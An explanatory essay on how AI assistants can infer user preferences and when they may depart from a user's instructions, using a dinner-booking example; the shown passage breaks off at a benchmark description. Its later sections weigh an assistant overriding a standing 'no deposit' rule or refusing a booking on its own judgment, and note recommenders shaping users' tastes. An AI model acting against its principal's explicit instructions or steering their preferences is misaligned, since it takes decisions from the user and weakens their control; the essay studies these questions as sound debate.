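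The person may also be planning several steps ahead, possibly on false information. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, somebody walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. They take a long route and end up at the café. They may have wanted to avoid walking past the donuts. Or, if the noodle shop is closed, they may have been heading there in the belief that it was open. The program therefore infers utilities and beliefs together, and reports which combinations would explain the route. It may infer that the person likes noodles if they thought the shop was open, but reach no conclusion about noodles if they didn't.

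### A stated goal as evidence

People also say what they want, and it is tempting to take an explicit instruction as final. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as one more piece of evidence. They were concerned with engineers who write a reward function, a formula that gives a robot points for what it does. An engineer tests the formula in the settings they have thought of, so it is a good guide to their aims in those settings and perhaps a poor one elsewhere. In slightly simplified notation:

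P(w | g, M) ∝ exp(β · E[g(ξ) | w, M])  
P(g | w, M) ∝ P(w | g, M) · P(g)

Here w is the goal the engineer wrote down, g is the true goal, and M is the setting they had in mind. ξ is what the robot would do in M if it pursued w, and g(ξ) is how well that behavior meets the true goal. β is how skilled the engineer is at writing goals. In the first line, an engineer is likely to write a goal if it leads to good behavior *in M*. The second line is Bayes' rule again.

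"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a grid called Lavaland. An engineer writes a reward function for a map of dirt, grass and targets, without considering lava. On a new map that is 5% lava, a robot that takes the function literally may drive through it. A robot using inverse reward design infers that any penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on the original map, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that lava is safe. Combined with a cautious planner, this kept the robot off the lava in the simple versions of the test. It worked less well when the robot first had to classify the terrain from noisy readings and could mistake lava for a target.

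Suppose the client once wrote "book the steakhouse for my meetings", when every meeting was a lunch with colleagues who eat meat. The client could have meant "always the steakhouse" or "the steakhouse, unless someone can't eat there", and both would have led to the same bookings. The assistant therefore can't tell from the instruction which one the client meant, and has to rely on what people generally want.

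Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution can make a robot miss good outcomes. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't mention will avoid lava, but also "a giant pot of gold". A booking assistant built this way would never book a new restaurant. The researchers expected that using the robot's uncertainty to ask its designer follow-up questions would work better.

### Assistance games

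So far the client has been a source of clues. In an assistance game the client is a second player who wants the assistant to understand. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

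where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the human's and robot's actions, θ is what the human wants, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula mentions teaching or asking. Both follow from it, because the robot does better for the human when it knows θ.

In one example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at θ = 0.51 and a staple at 1 − θ = 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 points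 on their own work but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The choice that is best for now does not always tell an assistant the most about a user's preferences. A client who knows that the assistant keeps notes might say "the steakhouse, since it's close" to guide later bookings, even though the reason makes no difference to today's.

The game has one human, so the guest's comfort counts only as far as the client cares about it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) let the robot serve several people and maximize the sum of their payoffs. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences. The paper studies how far having to act on a false preference discourages this, since someone who pretends to dislike a restaurant may have to stop eating there.

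### What people mean by what they say

In an assistance game, the robot can also consider why the human chose one action over another. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what a robot misses if it doesn't. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block must go on the side for shape A, but can go on the side or on top for shape B. The human puts it on the side.

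A literal robot assumes the human is simply building, as if alone. The move is certain under A and has a probability of one half under B, so the robot's belief in A can rise from its starting value b to at most

2b / (1 + b)

If the robot began with a 0.25 probability that the human wants A, it ends at 0.4 and still builds B. No move by the human would stop it. A pragmatic robot assumes that the human knows the robot is watching. It therefore infers that a block on the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have done better to put the block on top, where the robot couldn't misread it.

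The philosopher Paul Grice explained much of ordinary conversation this way. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, because a cooperative speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The rational speech act model turns this into Bayesian inference with two listeners and a speaker:

L₀(r | u) ∝ [u is true if r] · P(r)  
S₁(u | r) ∝ L₀(r | u)^α  
L₁(r | u) ∝ S₁(u | r) · P(r)

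L₀ is a literal listener who hears the remark u and rules out every meaning r that would make it false. The bracket is 1 if the remark is true and 0 if not. S₁ is a speaker who favors remarks that lead L₀ to the right meaning. L₁ is a pragmatic listener who works out what such a speaker must have meant. Fuller versions also penalize long remarks.

"I like that place" is true whether the client loves steak or wanted somewhere quiet. Suppose the client could instead have said "I love their steak", which is true only in the first case. With both reasons at 0.5 and α = 1, a steak lover would choose the vaguer remark one time in three, and a client who wanted quiet would choose it every time. A pragmatic listener therefore puts the chance that the client loves steak at 0.25. Although the remark sounds like praise for the steakhouse, it makes booking there riskier, because combining it with the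 three lunches puts the chance that the client loves steak at 0.58 instead of 0.80. Counting only the dinner, the two restaurants then almost tie, at 6.89 for the steakhouse and 6.85 for the Italian place, and asking is worth 1.69 points, more than twice as much as before.

However, that conclusion depends on which other remarks the listener thinks the speaker considered. If the client could also have said "it's so convenient", then a client who wanted quiet would have had a more informative remark available too. The vague remark would no longer favor either reason, and the probability would return to 0.80.

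The meaning of a remark also depends on what the conversation was about. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, draw on the linguistic idea of a "question under discussion". When friends are deciding where to eat, naming a nearby restaurant amounts to proposing it, and "My knee is hurting" is a request not to walk far. If someone had asked the client "Is the steakhouse all right for Tuesday?", then "I like that place" is a complete answer and gives no hint about steak, but a stored note normally leaves out the question.

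Some researchers doubt that robots should read people pragmatically, since people may not be trying to teach them anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic reading makes a robot more responsive to the human's signals even when its model of the human is wrong. It seems sensible to read the client's bookings literally, since the client booked lunch in order to have lunch, but to read the remark pragmatically, since the client made it to be understood.

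### Adding a language model

All these methods need a list of candidate reasons and a probability for each choice or remark given each reason. In laboratory studies, researchers write these by hand. A language model can propose reasons for almost any situation, so several groups use one to supply them for the Bayesian calculation. Other work trains models to do the inference themselves or to ask better questions.

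Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe an early example, first presented at a workshop in 2024. The system keeps a short list of possible goals in plain English. To update it, the system prompts a language model to role-play a person with each goal in turn, and measures how probable the model finds the words the user actually said:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) · P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) · P(g′)

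where g is a goal, u is what the user said, and the sum runs over every goal g′ on the list. One entry is an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no particular aim. If the user's words fit that entry best, the list has probably missed something, and the system asks the model for new goals.

Ma and colleagues tested this on ten grocery-shopping tasks and five household-robot tasks, with a language model playing the user. They compared the full system with one version that chose among goals just by prompting a model and another that kept no goals and only read the conversation. The full system did better than the first version, but human raters saw no significant advantage over the second in either setting. Because there were 15 tasks and a simulated user, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

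Later hybrids did better on more controlled problems. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model estimate how likely each action was under each possible preference, then used ordinary arithmetic for the final Bayesian step. In their main test, somebody walks past an open Chinese restaurant until they can see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. Most people would guess that they wanted Japanese food. The hybrid, built on GPT-4o, assigned a probability of 48.4% to the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican, one of 20 candidate explanations. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2%, or 11.9% when prompted to go through the steps of the inference in one reply. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the hybrid gave that ranking only 0.3%.

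With two other prompting methods, which had the model reason in repeated rounds, the model became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food because the person had ended up with it. An assistant makes the same mistake when it infers from three confirmation emails that a user loves steak.

A second test by Gelpí and colleagues is even closer to the client dinner. Carol is planning a surprise party for her coworker Alice and has watched her choose four meals. In three, Alice ate something she wouldn't normally pick, because of illness, the location or what was available. The fourth was Thai. The hybrid put 37.1% probability on two of Alice's real preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7% for the language model alone, which put 62.2% on "plain" or "comfort" food. This was a single scenario, with another language model playing Alice, but it shows the hybrid discounting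 choices that the situation explains.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave the language model a larger job. It reads a description of the scene and writes a small program that specifies what the person can do, see and want. An inverse-planning engine then runs the program backwards from the person's actions. One test showed a student walking around a campus in search of a food truck, some of which were out of sight. The researchers compared each system's ratings with those of human observers:

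| System | Correlation with people on what the student believed | Correlation on what the student wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, using Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Same program, but Gemini makes the inference | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The middle rows show that writing down the structure of the problem didn't help Gemini at all until a separate engine did the inference. But o3, a model trained to reason at length, did much better than Gemini without any engine, and it roughly matched the hybrid on most of a set of puzzles about keys and doors. Models have improved considerably since then, so the engine may add less now.

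Human agreement is also a limited standard, because the observers could share a mistake about what the student wanted. Ying and colleagues also had to spell out the possible actions and rules of each scene, even that people can't walk through buildings. Everyday situations, such as taking a guest to dinner, don't come with their rules spelled out.

### When wants and mistakes look alike

Every method above assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what is left without that assumption, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases:

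p(R) = π

π is the person's policy, meaning everything they would do in every state. An observer can see π at best, and has to split it into p and R. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the same π. At least three pairs fit the client's bookings:

- The client likes the steakhouse and chooses well.
- The client hates the steakhouse and reliably chooses whatever they like least.
- The client doesn't care where they eat and books the steakhouse by rote.

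Another hundred lunches wouldn't help, since all three predict the same bookings.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right one, even though the second and third explanations seem silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanation in which the client hates steak adds only two minus signs to the one in which the client likes it, so it is almost as short. The explanation in which the client books by rote describes only the behavior, with no account of wants or biases, so it is probably shorter than the true one. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They claim the result only for "reasonable" languages.

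This problem goes beyond the ordinary ambiguity of behavior, which more varied observation can reduce. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an observer can always invent rewards that fit a record perfectly, by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Such rewards fit the lunches but may predict the dinner badly. The paper also cites a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards up to a constant. One evening booking would probably reveal more about the client than several more lunches. But the proof assumes that the planner is known, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't grant that assumption.

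How much an observer can learn depends heavily on what it assumes about how the person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still discovering what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become nearly optimal on average over time, it can work out their favorite option in each state but generally learns nothing about how they rank the rest. This is a problem in the dinner example, where the guest rules out the favorite and the assistant needs the second choice. If the observer instead assumes the noisy choice rule from inverse planning, it can recover the whole ranking.

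AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. He considered the problem wide open. More accurate prediction doesn't solve it, because a perfect model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system has to know which parts of their behavior are mistakes, so the model of those mistakes is, in his words, "the main affair".

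Christiano made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave sensibly enough for a simple model of error to be roughly right. He gave driving from one place to another as an example, and designing a city as a counterexample. Booking dinner is a narrow domain like driving, so an assistant needs only a mild assumption to rule out the possibility that a client hates steak and keeps ordering it by mistake. Personal assistants face harder cases in areas such as spending, drinking and work, where a person's habits may conflict with what they want.

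### Assumptions that help

An assistant needs some information from outside the record of a person's choices. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's behavior but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive has the same chance of picking each action in both worlds. Its chances of picking the right action in each world therefore can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time, however long the archive is. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a justified reason to rule out one of the worlds can show which world is the real one.

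In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out when experiments help an observer detect a user's bias. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but the observer sees only the choices. A user who registers only half of their good experiences behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world with half as many good experiences, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching. Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If the observer makes a favorite option fail several times in a row, a sufficiently confident user with confirmation bias will keep choosing it, but an unbiased user will not. The researchers prove that a finite run of failures is enough to tell these two users apart, but leave open whether watching alone could do so.

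An assistant shouldn't book a client several bad steak dinners just to see how the client reacts. It can suggest a different restaurant, or ask. But the client's answer helps only if people mostly mean what they say and know what they like. That is also an assumption about the planner, though it is much easier to accept than most. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. A language model trained on human writing has plausibly absorbed many of them, which would help to explain why it can suggest sensible reasons for a booking.

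Another response is to build particular mistakes into the model. In one case studied by Evans and colleagues, a person eats at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. Their program allowed for temptation by letting people overvalue whatever they could have immediately. It still put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, because the route to the café went nowhere near the donut shop and the other two routes passed it. When 120 people judged similar walks, they also rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. The program would have missed any bias the researchers had not built into it.

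A more general approach starts from the limits of human thinking instead of a list of biases. The standard model in preference learning, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to exp(β · f(x)), where f(x) is its value to the person and β is their consistency. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, replace this with a person who can't see the values clearly:

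ũᵢ ~ N(f(xᵢ), σ²)  
choice = the option i with the highest E[uᵢ | ũ, õ]

In this model, the person has a noisy estimate ũᵢ of each option's true value uᵢ = f(xᵢ), where σ sets the amount of noise. They also make rough comparisons õ, such as which of two hotels is cheaper, and pick the option that seems best given both. Adding an inferior option can change their choice without changing what they want, because beating it on every count is evidence that another option is good. The switch is a sensible response to poor information, even though it looks like an unstable preference.

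A version of this model predicted better than Bradley–Terry on all four sets of human choices. Its prediction error, based on the probability it assigned to the choices people made, was about 6% lower for hotels and 4% lower for rental properties. For hypothetical cars, a simpler model that adjusts each feature's weight to the menu did slightly better. Researchers designed the hotel and property questions to provoke menu effects, so the gains would probably be smaller for ordinary choices, especially since the menu mattered little when people chose among everyday activities.

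Better prediction alone can't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because assuming that the client hates steak and always chooses badly also predicts the bookings perfectly. The case for De Peuter and colleagues' model depends on separate evidence about how people perceive and compare options, which gives an observer some reason to treat certain inconsistencies as noise. The model covers only mistakes in perceiving or comparing options. A client who picked the steakhouse to impress a colleague made no such mistake, and an assistant could recognize that motive only if it was among the possible reasons it considered.

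## When an assistant may depart from what the user said

An assistant could work out exactly what the client would enjoy and still lack the authority to book it. Inference can show that the client would probably be happier at another restaurant. Whether the assistant may act on that conclusion against the client's words depends on who gets to decide. Three versions of the dinner bring out the disagreement:

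- The client once said "I like that place" about the steakhouse, and now wants a dinner with a vegetarian guest.
- The client has a standing instruction, "Never book anywhere that takes a deposit." The only nearby restaurant with both a good steak and proper vegetarian dishes asks for a refundable $20.
- The client names a satay restaurant for the dinner. The assistant has read an email in which the guest mentions a severe peanut allergy.

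### The case for deference

On one view, the assistant should point out any risks or other considerations the user may have missed, then respect the user's choice. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes a forceful statement of this view: users have to live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives, so the model should treat them as intelligent adults, and substituting its own judgment would usurp a decision that belongs to them.

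Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* cites John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders rely on general presumptions that are likely to be wrong or misapplied. For example, an assistant might presume that vegetarians dislike steakhouses, but the client may know that this guest used to work at the steakhouse and loves its mushroom pie.

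That argument gets weaker as assistants learn more about their users. An assistant that has read ten years of email might predict the client's enjoyment better than the client can. But the client is still the host and has the right to make a mistake about the dinner. Deference also makes an assistant predictable. A client who forbids deposits can stop checking for them only if the assistant never makes exceptions. If it pays a deposit whenever it thinks a dinner deserves one, the client has to check every booking, even if the rule is foolish and all the exceptions are good ones.

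### Serving the user's interests

People often want things they would rather not want. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching preferences is an inadequate goal for AI, because preferences are unstable and what people want now often conflicts with their longer-term good. The paper argues that AI systems should support human flourishing, which includes health, close relationships and a sense of purpose.

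Taken alone, that would let an assistant overrule users for their own good. Laukkonen and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving the choice of goals to the user. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users let a system steer their daily choices toward deeper goals they have chosen, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. For example, an assistant has a reason to question a steak dinner if the user has asked for help eating less meat, but not if only the developer thinks people eat too much of it. Users may also choose an assistant that simply follows instructions.

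This settles who picks the goal, but not what should happen when a client who asked for help wants a steak anyway. Laukkonen and colleagues list that as an open question, along with who has the right to answer it.

Deferring to users is hardest when their words are a poor guide to their own will. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly, and that someone who has gradually handed over their judgment to a machine may be quite content. An assistant that does what such people say could be serving the pressure on them rather than their own will. These cases are rare in restaurant bookings, but an assistant that also handles money or medical appointments will encounter some.

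*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a more familiar model, the fiduciary, a person such as a trustee or lawyer who has a duty to act in someone else's interest. A fiduciary assistant would put the user's interests ahead of keeping them engaged with the product, and might sometimes act against their expressed desires. The paper considers the objection that such an assistant would refuse to recommend a vape, and replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, so it can give guidance and still respect the user's choice. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves little difference between a fiduciary assistant and a deferential one, since both would mention the health risk and then help.

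### The standards of the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the standards of its role rather than start from preferences or interests. A person's preferences conflict across situations and change over time, sometimes in response to oppression or addiction, so something else has to determine which of them an assistant should serve. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, much as people already judge secretaries and waiters by what the job requires.

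In their sketch of that ideal, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, and it avoids carrying preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It recognizes that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, but it doesn't manipulate those values. It also respects other people, so if someone wants to hurt another person out of anger, it might try to dissuade them and might refuse to do the harm itself.

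On this account, the assistant promotes its user's interests only within limits that protect everyone else, so the guest's interests count even if the client doesn't care about the guest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and argue that a limited set of norms is easier to agree on and comply with than a huge number of individual preferences. The standards can also be published, and an assistant that followed published norms would be more predictable than one that followed its own estimate of what is good for the client.

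However, the sketch lacks detail where the client most needs it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that values "can" take priority over requests but don't say when, and they leave the full list of standards for society to decide. Two conscientious human assistants could easily disagree about whether to pay the deposit.

### Reasoning with the user

A fourth answer is that the assistant should raise the conflict and let the user resolve it. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) develops this for AI advisers that learn a particular user's values. Lang's adviser keeps one model of the user as they are now and another of the person they would like to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap.

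Suppose a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous homestay host has offered. The adviser's model of who the user wants to be is a strict vegetarian, so it advises against the dish. The user replies that this isn't who they want to be. Lang sees three possible explanations:

1. The adviser's model was wrong.
2. The user's values have changed.
3. The user still holds the old values and is making excuses, or doesn't know their own mind.

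If an adviser always accepts a user's claim that they don't hold a value, it will indulge every lapse, but if it never does, it will hold people to values they have abandoned. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem and proposes addressing it through "co-reasoning", in which the adviser asks what changed and both sides have to be able to give reasons. If the user says they never held the value, that suggests the adviser's model of them is faulty, whereas saying they no longer hold it suggests their values have changed. An abrupt, major and unexplained change needs more justification than a small one. The user has to explain why the adviser should believe their values have changed, but doesn't have to defend the new values.

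The best argument for this approach is that some decisions can't be predicted from a person's existing preferences. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses hard choices, in which neither option is better but they aren't exactly equal. A person settles such a choice by committing to one option. An AI system can help them think about the commitment, but there is no existing preference for it to predict. The client may face such a choice when deciding how much a guest's pleasure should count against their own.

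Lang describes co-reasoning as a middle ground between paternalism and docility, and says that the adviser has no veto. But the adviser controls its own model of the user and can refuse to revise it until the user explains themselves. A client who says "I've stopped caring about deposits" and declines to elaborate might therefore keep getting recommendations based on the old rule. Lang also admits that in the trickiest cases, telling a real change from an excuse through conversation seems almost hopeless. The effort may be worthwhile for someone rethinking their moral commitments, but a client who wants a table for Thursday is unlikely to welcome it.

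### How the law reads an instruction

Human agents face the same problem, which courts have long worked on. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is an influential summary of the American law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and is subject to that person's control. The agent must follow all of the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal has given. The principal doesn't have to justify withdrawing that authority and ordinarily only has to tell the agent, a much lighter burden than Lang places on users.

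That looks like plain deference until the agent has to decide what an instruction means. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces section 2.02, which deals with this:

- If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs.
- If not, the agent should read the words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty to the principal.
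- The agent may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act".

An agent told to drive a package across the country can buy gas but not a gaming system. The timing in the last rule also matters, because the agent must interpret an instruction from March using what it knows on the day of the dinner. Under section 3.09, authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action.

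Knowing what the principal meant can also narrow an agent's authority. In one casebook problem, a photographer lets a business manager deposit checks, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements. A magazine's check has a notice on the back saying that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. Under the first rule, the manager has no authority to give up the photographer's claims, even though depositing the check seems to require it.

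*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment on section 2.02 that tells agents to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". This can mean departing from the principal's explicit words, and sometimes the agent has to ask for clarification. The paper also cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's question of whether an agent may disregard a known preference that makes no difference to the principal's economic interests, if the agent thinks acting on it would be misguided. The deposit rule is close to such a case, since the money is refundable. The duty to comply with lawful instructions suggests that the answer is no.

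Agents also owe a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this duty exists partly because principals can't spell out every desire. It fills the gaps by requiring the agent to act for the principal's benefit and not its own. An assistant that favored restaurants that pay its developer a commission would violate this duty, whether or not the client had mentioned commissions.

The comparison has limits. An agent must pass on facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want, but *Governing AI Agents* notes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows". It is also unclear what a reasonable person would conclude if, like the assistant, they had three stored notes and had never met the client.

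### Three bookings compared

Applied to the three bookings, the views come out roughly as follows:

| | "I like that place" | "Never book anywhere that takes a deposit" | Satay for a guest with a peanut allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Set the taste aside | Obey, and mention the restaurant this rules out | Warn the client, but don't help with serious harm |
| User's interests | Set the taste aside | Advise paying; pay only if the client has authorized such exceptions | Warn the client, who wouldn't want to injure a guest |
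| Role standards | Set the taste aside | Ask, or obey | Warn the client, and refuse if the danger is real |
| Joint reasoning | Set the taste aside | Ask whether the rule should apply here | Raise the conflict; the client decides |
| Agency law | Set the taste aside | Obey, or ask if the meaning is in doubt | Warn the client; obey if the instruction is lawful |

All the views agree in the first column because the assistant isn't overruling the client. "I like that place" was a comment about lunch, not a request, so even a strictly obedient assistant can disregard it when choosing a restaurant for dinner. If the client then says they did mean the steakhouse, the assistant may book it under every view. A vegetarian guest with only side dishes to eat would have a dull evening, but the client, as host, is free to make that choice.

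They disagree about the deposit rule because it plainly applies. "Anywhere" includes this restaurant, and paying would override the instruction. The assistant could argue that the client wrote the rule after losing money on a cancelled meal and never had refundable deposits in mind. If so, it would only be setting the rule aside, which everyone permits. But an assistant can redescribe almost any override this way, by finding a purpose behind the instruction that favors what it wanted to do. The legal test helps somewhat. If the assistant knows that the client meant all deposits, it cannot make this argument. If it is only guessing at the purpose, it has reason to ask the client before paying.

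In the peanut allergy case, the disagreement is mostly about whether the guest's interests count. The specification in *SIGMA* asks for deference on matters that are legitimately the user's to decide, and excludes help with genuinely harmful conduct. Another person's allergy is not the user's to decide about, and ignoring it could count as harmful conduct. Joint reasoning handles the case less well, because a conversation between client and assistant leaves out the person at risk. Lang suggests that an adviser could refuse to serve users with the most repugnant values, but puts more hope in the scrutiny that comes from having to give reasons. That scrutiny does little to protect the guest if the client remains unmoved.

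*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law covers third parties as well as principals and agents. For example, it addresses when a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs. Liability gives the client a reason to be careful, but booking a table is presumably lawful, so the duty to obey might still apply. Of the four views, only the role standards give the assistant its own direct reason to protect the guest.

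Even so, the assistant should warn the client before refusing. The client has most likely forgotten about the allergy, and a one-sentence reminder would fix that. It's also possible that the guest called the kitchen and chose the restaurant, in which case Mill's point about local knowledge applies and refusing would be meddling.

### Guesses presented as the user's true wish

An assistant that may act on what a user really wants can present its own guess as the user's wish. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motivations from their behavior and acts on them, warns that AI systems often phrase their outputs with an authority that hides subjective judgments. If an assistant says "You'd prefer somewhere quieter," the user has little to check. "Your last three lunches were at quiet places, so I looked for another" shows the evidence, so the user can point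 out that a colleague chose all three.

A user who wrongly thinks that the machine knows them better than they know themselves may also accept a false description and then change to fit it. Lang calls this the interference problem. Villiger, drawing on earlier work by Sharadin, explains how a similar change can happen even if the system never describes the user. A system that predicts preferences can become more accurate by learning what people like, or by changing what they like to match its predictions. Someone who keeps watching the films a streaming service recommends may come to enjoy that kind of film, because repeated exposure tends to increase liking.

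If an assistant wrongly decides that a client loves Italian food and books it ten times, the client may come to love it. The client's satisfaction with those bookings would then be poor evidence that the assistant had understood the client in the first place.

Lang suggests that advisers should stick to factual claims and minimally biased wording unless the user has chosen a more forceful style, but this depends on the developer's cooperation. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, Lang (2025) considers the objection that companies or governments could use such advisers to manipulate people with less power. Lang answers that the proposed design should rule out third-party interference if developers honor it. A developer with something to sell has a motive not to, so the legal duty of loyalty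 may matter more here than good design.

### Disclosure, reversal and asking

An assistant should at least tell the client about a departure, but the timing matters. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal's consent can excuse otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent has disclosed the material facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. By that standard, a general "do whatever you think best" in the settings menu would not be enough. Nor would a message saying "I paid the deposit", because it tells the client about the payment without having asked for consent.

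*Situating Vulnerability* argues that disclosure alone can't protect a user's autonomy, because people may agree to something without really deciding on it. It recommends checking whether the user had real alternatives, acted for their own reasons, and could have disagreed. When helping a user book a dinner, for example, an assistant could show a restaurant that requires a deposit next to the best one that doesn't.

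An action that the client can undo is a smaller intrusion than one they can't. Even a refundable deposit still requires the client to notice it, object and get the money back, possibly after the guest has received the address. Some assistants can't cancel the tables they book. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) adds that having the final choice over an AI system's output does not by itself give users control over the action it carries out, and examines whether they can revise an earlier direction. A client who cancels the booking but can't correct the note that led to it will probably see the same restaurant again next month. *Brave New Nudge* objects more broadly to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for "Choice Engines", which steer people toward better choices but let them opt out. It argues that the opt-out doesn't cure the paternalism.

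That leaves asking, which has a cost. *Governing AI Agents* points out that requests for clarification can undermine the value of delegating at all. The usual calculation compares this cost with what the answer is worth as information. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the client would waive the deposit rule. Compared with booking somewhere that takes no deposit, paying gains 2 points if the assistant is right and loses 10 if it is wrong:

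pay without asking: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4  
ask first: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9

Asking adds 0.5 points, so if the interruption subtracts 0.6, the assistant should pay without asking. Someone who cares only about the client's interests could accept that. A defender of deference would object that the assistant lacks permission, and that being 95% sure of getting permission isn't the same as having it. A larger penalty for breaking a rule would change the result, but somebody has to set it, and the obvious person is the client.

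Both sides can agree that the assistant should ask when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. It should not book the satay restaurant while it waits to hear about the allergy, because losing a table matters far less than an allergic reaction. If the client is on a plane and tables are going fast, the assistant can hold one that needs no deposit and send a message about the other. *Behavior Latticing* suggests letting users edit what a system proposes, which would combine the disclosure and the question.

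The wording of the question can still steer the answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, deducts 8 points from an assistant that makes an important decision for the user or pushes hard for one option. It deducts 4 for subtler steering, such as a leading statement. An assistant that asked "Shall I pay the small refundable deposit so your guest can eat properly?" would probably lose 4 points. If the client says yes, the assistant should record permission for this deposit only, because the client hasn't withdrawn the rule.

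## Tests that change only the situation

All the views of an assistant's authority imply that it should ignore "I like that place" when choosing a restaurant for the client's dinner. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models do so. The earlier experiments tested only whether models follow preferences at all, so a model that booked the steakhouse every time could have done very well on them.

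### Following a preference at all

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called PrefEval. They wrote 1,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later request, and expressed each preference three ways, once outright and twice through dialogue that only implied it. They designed the requests so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans, and the model fails if it sends them to a jazz club.

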